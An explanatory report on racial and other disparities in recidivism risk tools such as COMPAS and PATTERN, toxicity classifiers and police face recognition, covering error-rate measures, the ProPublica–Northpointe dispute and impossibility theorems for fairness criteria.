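# Discriminatory outcomes from recidivism prediction, toxicity detection and face recognition in use

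## How the three systems work and how their errors are counted

Courts, prisons, online platforms, police forces and shops use software to score people, posts and faces. A recidivism risk score estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or reconvicted within a set period. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text abusive, hateful or rude. Face recognition software measures how closely one face resembles another. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, journalists and official bodies have found that the mistakes all three make, and the consequences of those mistakes, often fall more heavily on some racial and other groups. They agree much less on how to measure that inequality, how much of it comes from the software rather than the institution using it, and what reduces it.

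### Recidivism tools

Most recidivism tools add up points. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) describes a tool that American courts use between arrest and trial. The tool predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. It uses nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. On the new-arrest scale, an earlier misdemeanor conviction adds one point and an earlier sentence to incarceration adds two. The tool converts the total to a score from 1 to 6.

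Other tools add a questionnaire. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use one such tool, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which dates from 2001. They fill in sections on accommodation, employability, drug misuse, temper control and attitudes. A calculator uses the person's sex, ages at first sanction and current conviction, number of previous sanctions and type of offence to estimate the percentage likelihood of proven reoffending within one year and within two. Further calculators combine that percentage with answers from the questionnaire. The campaign group Statewatch, in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* (2025), reported that staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, and that the scores inform decisions on bail, sentencing and the type of prison. Prisoners told the group that their files listed the wrong offences, or a co-defendant's, and that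 they had struggled to get the entries corrected.

Officials usually see a risk band, such as "low" or "high", and the band can have fixed consequences. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to sort prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk.

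### Toxicity classifiers

Developers build a toxicity classifier by having annotators mark toxic comments, then training a model to reproduce those marks on new text. The most widely studied example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

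Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers, found that annotators applied a looser rule and labelled a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive someone out. The model also has no information about who is speaking, to whom, or in what community, so a reclaimed slur between friends gets the same score as the same words aimed at a stranger.

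The software outputs a score between 0 and 1. Website operators choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic, and what happens next. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements. A moderator may see every comment with its score; the software may handle the clear cases and pass only those near the threshold to a person; or a site with little money may automatically delete everything above the threshold. Besides deleting posts, platforms also hold them temporarily, put them behind age barriers or warnings, block them in some countries, or stop recommending them.

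With a fixed threshold, a small difference in score can change the outcome. The social network Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier and applies rules to the scores it returns. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives the cut-off for a self-harm label as 0.96, so an image that scores 0.95 does not get the label, even if the violation would be obvious to a human reviewer.

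### Face searches

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) breaks face recognition into three steps. The software detects a face in an image, converts its features into a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with others to produce a similarity score. Unlocking a phone requires one comparison, with the owner's face, while a police search compares one face with many. Most of the disputes concern these one-to-many searches.

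In a retrospective search, police submit a probe image, such as a frame from a shop camera, and the software ranks stored faces by their similarity to it. An operator checks the candidates before passing a match to investigators. British forces search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. Live recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts nearby officers when a similarity score passes a threshold. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 and that 4.6 million faces were scanned across England and Wales in 2024.

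### Error rates, thresholds and calibration

The First Step Act risk assessment tool, PATTERN, illustrates how the error rates work. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 35,136 men who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Of every 1,000 men, PATTERN's general score put 102 in the minimum-risk band, 418 in low, 244 in medium and 236 in high. Within three years, 468 of the 1,000 had been rearrested or returned to federal custody. That share, 47%, is the group's base rate. The table counts those 468 as having reoffended and shows three possible cutoffs for predicting who will reoffend. The middle column uses the Bureau of Prisons' grouping, and the other two are calculated from the same figures.

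| Per 1,000 men | Flag low, medium and high | Flag medium and high | Flag high only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 458 | 327 | 183 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 440 | 153 | 53 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 10 | 141 | 285 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 92 | 379 | 479 |
| False positive rate | 83% | 29% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 2% | 30% | 61% |
| Positive predictive value | 51% | 68% | 78% |

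The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not be. In the middle column, 532 men did not reoffend, and the tool flagged 153 of them, or 29%. The false negative rate is the share missed among people who should be flagged, here 141 of 468, or 30%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, here 327 of 480, or 68%. The 153 men flagged wrongly are therefore 29% of those who did not reoffend and 32% of those flagged, and many public arguments about these tools depend on which of these two denominators the speaker is using.

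Raising the threshold from medium to high falsely flags 100 fewer men but misses 144 more who go on to reoffend. No choice of threshold lowers both error rates at once, which would require a score that better separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders. The usual measure of separation is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and PATTERN's AUC for these men is 0.775.

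A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. PATTERN's general score falls short of this, since the National Institute of Justice found that it overstates the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups, and much of the dispute over fairness measures comes from this conflict.

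Some scores do not correspond to any probability. COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the best-known controversy over racial bias, ranks people in tenths against other offenders, so an 8 is a high rank, not an 80% chance of reoffending. Perspective's developers scaled its output against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section. A Perspective score of 0.8 does not measure how severe a comment is or what share of readers would object to it.

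In content moderation, a high false positive rate means that a platform takes down legitimate speech, and a high false negative rate means that abuse stays up. Platforms seldom publish either rate. Meta publishes precision, also called positive predictive value. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision for the first half of the year as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Precision does not count the violating posts that Meta missed, and the headline figures do not show whose posts it wrongly removed.

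Face searches need their own pair of rates because the person in the probe image may not be in the database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for absent people that still return a candidate above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are present that return the right person. FPIR depends heavily on the size of the database. Suppose any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, and treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. The chance of at least one false candidate among *N* stored faces is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*, which is about 1% for a watchlist of 10,000 and almost 100% for a database of 16.5 million.

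The error rate for live face recognition also depends on the denominator. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, or about one in 200. POST gives the false positive rate for the same ten errors as 0.0003%, which makes sense only if the denominator is every face scanned, roughly three million. Neither rate includes wanted people who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert, because ordinary operations leave no record of them.

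### Three meanings of "discriminatory"

PATTERN illustrates three things people may mean when they call a system discriminatory: the system treats individuals differently because of their group, a neutral rule affects groups unequally, or errors are more common for one group than another.

It is openly designed to treat men and women differently. They have separate scoring sheets, and on the general tool the high band starts at 55 points for men and 53 for women. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and British lawyers call it direct discrimination. Whether a particular case is unlawful is a separate question.

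The score includes criminal history but not race. Among the men released in 2019, 33% of white men and 12% of Black men fell into the lowest category of criminal history. A rule that adds points for past convictions will therefore add more points to Black men's scores on average. This is disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, and the legal argument is usually about whether the institution can justify the rule.

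Unequal error rates are a statistical concept more than a legal one. PATTERN's general tool wrongly flags 29% of the men who do not reoffend and 11% of the women. It misses 30% of the men who do reoffend and 64% of the women. A man who is not arrested again has reason to complain that the tool wrongly flags men more often. A defender of the tool could answer that women reoffend less often than men (31% against 47%) and that a flag is about as reliable for either sex (68% correct for men, 61% for women).

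Removing the group label from a system addresses only different treatment. The other two kinds of inequality can remain, and equalizing the error rates may require a separate threshold for each group, which reintroduces different treatment.

### Output and outcome

An institution's rules and staff affect whether unequal scores lead to unequal outcomes. The Public Safety Assessment contains no recommendation to release or detain anyone. Local officials write a table that links scores to release conditions (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research), and the judge makes the decision. Two counties can therefore use the same tool on similar defendants and jail very different numbers of them. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and Meta (2022) describes a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The Metropolitan Police's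 2,067 correct live face recognition alerts led to only 962 arrests.

Staff can correct a biased output, as when an operator rejects a wrong match, or they can accept it, and some wrongful arrests began that way. An unbiased output can also lead to unequal outcomes. The British government plans to send new camera vans to high-crime areas, and people who live there will pass the cameras more often than others do. They would be falsely flagged more often even if the software erred equally often on every face.

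Changing the rules for using a tool can change outcomes without changing its software. In April 2022 the US attorney general moved the cut-points between PATTERN's risk bands. Each person's score stayed the same, but the National Institute of Justice reports that the change reduced the tool's racial impact.

### Kinds of evidence

Records of scored people are the largest source of evidence on recidivism tools. Researchers use them to compare predictions with later outcomes, but the recorded outcome is usually an arrest. If police stop and arrest one group more readily, the records overstate that group's offending, and a tool can look accurate because it predicts police behavior. This error in the recorded outcome is called label bias. The Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a reconviction measure that might reduce it. Mathematical results don't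 depend on these records. They establish which fairness measures can be satisfied at the same time, but not which of them a court or a platform ought to care about.

Laboratory and benchmark tests let researchers control the inputs, but their weak point is the labels used to count errors. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues note that comparing error rates across groups assumes that the benchmark's labels are right and that no group's examples contain more borderline cases than another's. Some systems also make fewer errors in tests than in use. POST cites a finding that the error rate of live face recognition rises by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment.

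Field experiments, in which researchers randomly decide which judges or cases get a score, come closest to isolating a tool's effect. But they are rare and limited to one court and one period, often with too few cases to compare groups. Observing a deployed system captures real use, but outsiders can see little of how the system works. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) had to infer which labels were automated from how fast they appeared, attributing those that took seconds to software and those that took hours or days to people. The company's transparency reports were the only other source.

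Case reports show how an error led to a person being jailed or an account being suspended. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed. Official inquiries can demand documents that no researcher would get, but they tend to start after something has gone wrong, and their terms of reference limit what they examine.

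## Records of scored defendants: COMPAS and the tools that followed

The most analysed records of scored people come from Broward County, Florida. The county used COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores, looked up what the defendants did next, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe and a group of criminologists studied the same records and concluded that it was not. Both sides' main figures can be calculated from the same small table.

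### ProPublica's analysis

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanors, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street, and her COMPAS risk score was 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

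ProPublica presents its statistical argument in a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The sheriff's office released scores for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records running to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. A person counted as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. After the reporters removed people with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 remained.

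COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated any score above low as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. With that threshold, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants low risk.

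A separate score for violent offences had a similar imbalance, with false positive rates of 38% for Black and 18% for white defendants. It was also a poor predictor, as only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

ProPublica then ran a regression that controlled for sex, age bracket, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the current charge, and whether the defendant later reoffended. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. This result has held up less well than the error rates.

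### The replies from Northpointe and criminologists

Northpointe's reply, by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), instead calculated rates among the defendants COMPAS flagged, of whom 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The argument for this measure is that a judge looking at a flagged defendant doesn't know who will reoffend, and needs the flag to indicate the same chance of reoffending for everyone. The company also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which is similar for the two groups, at 64% for Black and 67% for white defendants by ProPublica's counts.

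Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, checked COMPAS for bias using a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is fair if a given score predicts the same result in every group. Among the 5,278 Black and white defendants they studied, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants in the low-risk band were rearrested. The figures were 56% and 53% in the medium band, and 75% and 73% in the high band. Once their model included the COMPAS score, adding the defendant's race made no significant difference to its predictions. The score also separated reoffenders from non-reoffenders about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.70 for Black and 0.69 for white defendants.

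So the score was roughly calibrated by race. Black defendants in each band were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in the same band, so the small differences do not suggest that COMPAS exaggerated Black defendants' chances of rearrest. The score was less well calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

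Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for merging the medium and high score bands, and said the usual practice is to try the split both ways. ProPublica had done this, and found that when only high scores counted as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Flores and colleagues had a stronger objection to ProPublica's claim that the gap between high and low scorers was narrower for Black defendants. ProPublica had treated that difference as real, although it missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance even in a sample of more than 10,000.

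They also pointed out that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, though Northpointe had designed them for people on probation. But Broward County was using the scales on people awaiting trial, so this objection applies at least as much to the county.

Both sides' main figures can still be right. In ProPublica's file, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the two sides' measures conflict when base rates are that far apart.

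### An error in the two-year sample

Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which the defendants had been scored and found a mistake that both sides had missed. Because the court records stopped on 1 April 2016, only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had applied that limit to people who did not reoffend, but not to those who did. The file therefore included 998 reoffenders scored later in 2014, but no non-reoffenders scored in those months.

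Removing the 998 lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table shows how the disputed measures change. The last row is calculated from the published predictive values.

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
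| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| Rated low but reoffended | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 reoffenders removed had scores similar to those of the rest. Of those removed, 62% had scored above low, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders.

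Northpointe's finding still holds after the correction, but less strongly. A flag is less reliable for both groups, and the gap between them grows from four percentage points to six. Across all defendants, the share of flagged people who reoffended drops from 61% to 52%. The criminologists used ProPublica's data, so their rearrest rates are also too high. In the corrected figures, Black defendants still reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label, so the correction does not support the idea that COMPAS overstated Black defendants' risk of rearrest.

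Nearly all of this argument was about Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) focused on Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them too.

### Age, secrecy and simpler predictions

Northpointe does not publish the COMPAS formula. Rudin and colleagues, in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of it from the Broward records. The score did not appear to depend linearly on age, although Northpointe had said it did. After they subtracted their estimate of the age component, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

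This weakens ProPublica's regression, which sorted defendants into just three age brackets (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). If Black defendants in a bracket were younger on average than white defendants in the same bracket, some of the effect of age would have appeared as an effect of race. This criticism doesn't apply to the false positive and false negative rates, which don't depend on the regression.

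The reconstruction is a hypothesis that nobody outside the company can confirm while the formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues were at least as worried about simple mistakes. COMPAS uses a survey of more than 130 questions, and their analysis suggested that scores may often be miscomputed. Defendants can't see the calculation, so they have little chance of noticing an error.

It is also unclear whether such a long survey improves predictions. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited people online, gave them short descriptions of Broward defendants, and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants needed no background in criminal justice, but their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, which is right about 65% of the time in these records. A simple statistical model that used only a defendant's age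 and number of previous convictions was also about as accurate.

The volunteers' errors also differed by the defendant's race, even when the descriptions omitted it, so the imbalance is hard to attribute to something hidden in Northpointe's formula. A person or program that relies on age and criminal history will tend to produce it wherever those facts and rearrest rates differ between groups.

### Yearly reviews of PATTERN

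PATTERN, the federal prison tool, is much easier to examine. Its scoring sheets are public, and the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to revalidate it every year and check it for racial disparities.

The first review, in January 2021, found discrepancies in how the department had scored and coded the items, and the department rebuilt the tool as version 1.3, which took effect in April 2022. The new version predicts rearrest better than COMPAS does, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.79 according to the National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). But the reviews published in 2021, 2023 and 2024 all found its general score miscalibrated by race, a fault the original version also had.

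The National Institute of Justice's August 2024 review compared people from different groups who had the same score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men with the same score to be rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years. Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely.

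The results for women were similar. The general score overstated the risk of Black women by 7.9 points and of Hispanic women by 4.4, and understated the risk of Native American women by 11.1. The overstatement for Black men and women had grown since the previous review. On the score for violent offences, however, PATTERN understated Black men's risk by 4.9 points relative to white men.

The next table shows the men's results on the general score. The first four rows give the share of men in each band who reoffended within three years, calculated from the counts in the same review. In the error rates, a medium or high score counts as a flag.

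| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum band | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low band | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium band | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High band | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |

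Northpointe could answer ProPublica by saying that a COMPAS flag was at least as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. The Justice Department can't say the same of PATTERN's general score, because a flag is less likely to be correct for a Black man than for a white man. Among men who don't reoffend, Black men are also about twice as likely as white men to be flagged.

PATTERN has the same false positive rate for Native American men as for Black men, 41%, but it understates Native American men's risk. So many of them reoffend (72% within three years) that their scores are too low even though most are in the upper bands. Comparing only false positive rates would wrongly suggest that the tool treats the two groups alike.

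### What the band means for a prisoner

The band affects when a prisoner can leave. Credits earned through programmes can bring forward a move to a halfway house or home confinement, or shorten the prison term. Prisoners in any band can earn credits if their offence is eligible, but according to a federal court opinion, *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025), the credits are applied only if the prisoner scores minimum or low. In the figures above, Native American men in the low band reoffended about as often as Black men in the medium band (56% and 55%), but only the men in the low band can have their credits applied.

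To count as lower risk and qualify for the faster rate of credits, a prisoner must score minimum or low on both the general and the violent tool. In the group released in the year to September 2019, 47% of men and 80% of women would have met this requirement at their last assessment. For Black men, the two tools err in opposite directions relative to white men, and neither error alone is enough to determine how many of them lose credits as a result.

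Of the male prisoners assessed at least twice, 30% were in a lower band on the general tool at their last assessment than at their first, and 3% were in a higher one. But completing programmes affects a score less than age and criminal history do. A man under 26 receives 35 points for his age, five short of the medium band, and a long criminal history can add as many as 40. Completing 11 or more programmes takes off 12. About a third of the average fall in men's general scores came from getting older.

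The Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists no revalidation of PATTERN after August 2024, although one is required every year. The consultants who carry out these reviews told a criminology conference that PATTERN's scores "do not seem fair" (Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque, 2025, *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*). Adding a penalty for unfairness when building the model improved calibration within groups but made the predictions less accurate. When they required perfect calibration, the model assigned everyone the average rearrest rate, so it could no longer distinguish between people at higher and lower risk.

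### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Audits from outside the United States are rarer. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk, and the ratings inform decisions such as whether to grant leave or parole. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined the tool from the outside in *Automating (In)Justice?* (2024), using interviews and data on released prisoners.

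Eticas found that prisoners often knew nothing about RisCanvi, and that many staff did not trust it and had no training in how it weighted its items. The data did not show the robust relationship between risk factors, behaviour and scores that a reliable tool should have. Eticas doubted that RisCanvi was producing consistent scores, which is a more basic complaint than the one about COMPAS in Florida, where the argument was over who was harmed by the errors of a moderately accurate score.

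### Arrests and decisions

All the American figures above depend on what the authorities recorded. ProPublica counted jail bookings, and the federal reviews count rearrests and returns to federal custody. In such records, people who commit crimes without being caught count as successes, and people arrested for crimes they did not commit count as reoffenders. Flores and colleagues accept that differences in rearrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour. When records have this kind of label bias, even a score perfectly calibrated to them can exaggerate how much crime a group commits.

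ProPublica's data also do not show whether the judge who set a defendant's bail looked at the score, or would have decided differently without it. Barenstein notes that it is unclear how much, if at all, judges rely on such scores when setting bail. A false positive in the Broward table is a wrong label, and some of the people who received one may have been released the same day.

The reviews of PATTERN so far cover people who left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020. Researchers worked out their scores afterwards from old files, so nobody in those samples stayed in prison longer because of a PATTERN score. The next review was due to be the first to include people whom the prisons had scored before release.

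*Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, reported that the Bureau of Prisons had completed only about 75% of initial risk assessments on time. The audit also looked at 29,934 people who became eligible between March and December 2024 to have credits applied. According to *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), a summary of the figures by the advocacy site BOP Reform, the bureau had not applied all the credits that 71% of them had earned toward a halfway house or home confinement. A prisoner can therefore be scored accurately and placed in the right risk band but still not get the earlier move that the band is supposed to allow.

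## Why the fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once

ProPublica judged COMPAS by its false positive and false negative rates, and Northpointe judged it by positive predictive value. Simple arithmetic links these three rates to the base rate, so any three of the four determine the last. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool must therefore differ between them on at least one of the three measures.

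### An identity linking the error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the equation and applied it to Broward County. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* reoffend. If the tool's false negative rate is FNR, it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people. If its positive predictive value is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

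FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants in ProPublica's file, *p* is 0.51, PPV is 0.63 and FNR is 0.28. The equation gives a false positive rate of 44%, which differs from ProPublica's count of 45% because of rounding. For white defendants, the inputs are 0.39, 0.59 and 0.48, and the equation gives 23%, the same as ProPublica's figure.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups. Its false positive rate must then be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The rates differ only because the first term of the equation, the odds of reoffending, is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. The table shows this tool and two alternatives, all calculated from the equation with the same base rates.

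| Measures made equal | PPV, Black / white | False negative rate, Black / white | False positive rate, Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | 60% / 60% | 35% / 35% | 45% / 28% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 60% / 60% | 60% / 35% | 28% / 28% |
| Both error rates | 71% / 60% | 35% / 35% | 28% / 28% |

The second tool fails to flag most Black reoffenders. Using the actual COMPAS figures, Chouldechova calculated that this approach would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. She thought the third approach might be preferable in some cases. A court could implement it by setting a separate threshold for each group, which would make a flag less reliable for white defendants.

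Barenstein's correction to the two-year sample worsens the conflict. With the corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, the ratio between the two groups' odds of reoffending rises from about 1.6 to about 1.8. If PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, their false positive rates must differ by the same ratio.

Chouldechova also calculated how the gap could affect defendants' penalties. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for Black non-reoffenders is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. For the first tool in the table, a six-month penalty would mean an average of about one extra month.

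### The theorem for risk scores

The identity covers tools that either flag a person or do not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and this holds in each group and for every score.
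- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a tool can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning, for recidivism, that they reoffend at the same rate. The first condition is calibration within each group: of the people given a 70% risk of reoffending, 70% do reoffend. The second is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group. These last two conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores.

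The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal its base rate, because ten people with a score of 30% must include three reoffenders. So in each group

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

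If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score that gives reoffenders the same average in both groups must give non-reoffenders different averages. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every reoffender scores 100% and every non-reoffender 0%. With Broward County's reoffending rates and an average score of 60% for reoffenders in both groups, Black non-reoffenders would average 42% and white non-reoffenders 26%.

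Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal base rates. The result holds however the score is produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk.

The conflict between fairness measures depends on the exact conditions required. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, and show that it is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates in nontrivial cases. Their result does not establish whether a court should accept the weaker condition.

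### The case for one threshold

If the measures conflict, someone has to choose between them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates are a poor guide to discrimination. They reason that if a society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, a court should detain anyone whose risk of violent crime is above 25%, whatever their race. The resulting false positive rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. A group with more people well above 25% will have more false positives, even though the court applied the same threshold to everyone.

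Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns how a court treats people close to the threshold, but error rates also count everyone far from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin charging many Black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the court releases them. This adds non-reoffenders to the denominator of the false positive rate for Black defendants, so the rate falls even though the policy has arguably harmed Black people.

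A developer can also lower a group's false positive rate by making its scores less accurate. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised the rates by blurring the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants. This reduced the AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, not much better than chance.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how equalising error rates would affect detention and violent reoffending. They built their own model of violent reoffending from the records of 3,377 Broward defendants and assumed that the court would detain 30% of them. Under a single risk threshold, 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants were detained, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. When the researchers equalised those rates, 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single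 threshold would have released. An equal number of riskier defendants were released in their place, and violent reoffending among released defendants rose by an estimated 7%. When the researchers equalised detention rates instead, the low-risk share of those detained was 17% and the estimated rise in violent reoffending was 9%.

In an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, the best risk threshold for everyone is 25%, but equal false positive rates require a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text reverses these two numbers, which contradicts its own explanation.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go home. Because much violence occurs within communities, Black neighbourhoods could suffer much of the harm from the higher threshold.

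These estimates rest on disputable assumptions. They measure violent crime by arrests, treat every detention as equally harmful and leave out long-term effects. They also hold the number of people detained constant, although a court could reduce wrongful detention in both groups by jailing fewer people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that supervision outside jail might be fairer and more effective. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups.

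### Error rates as a warning

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends a version of ProPublica's comparison. Hellman argues that fairness is mainly about how to treat people, while equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a flagged defendant. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it reflects how an institution weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that weighed these mistakes differently for Black and white defendants would be applying different standards by race.

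In Broward County, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). Hellman treats this difference as a reason to investigate but concedes that it doesn't prove unfairness. The rates cover everyone scored, including people with very different amounts of evidence against them, so unequal base rates can produce unequal ratios even when the same standard applies to everyone.

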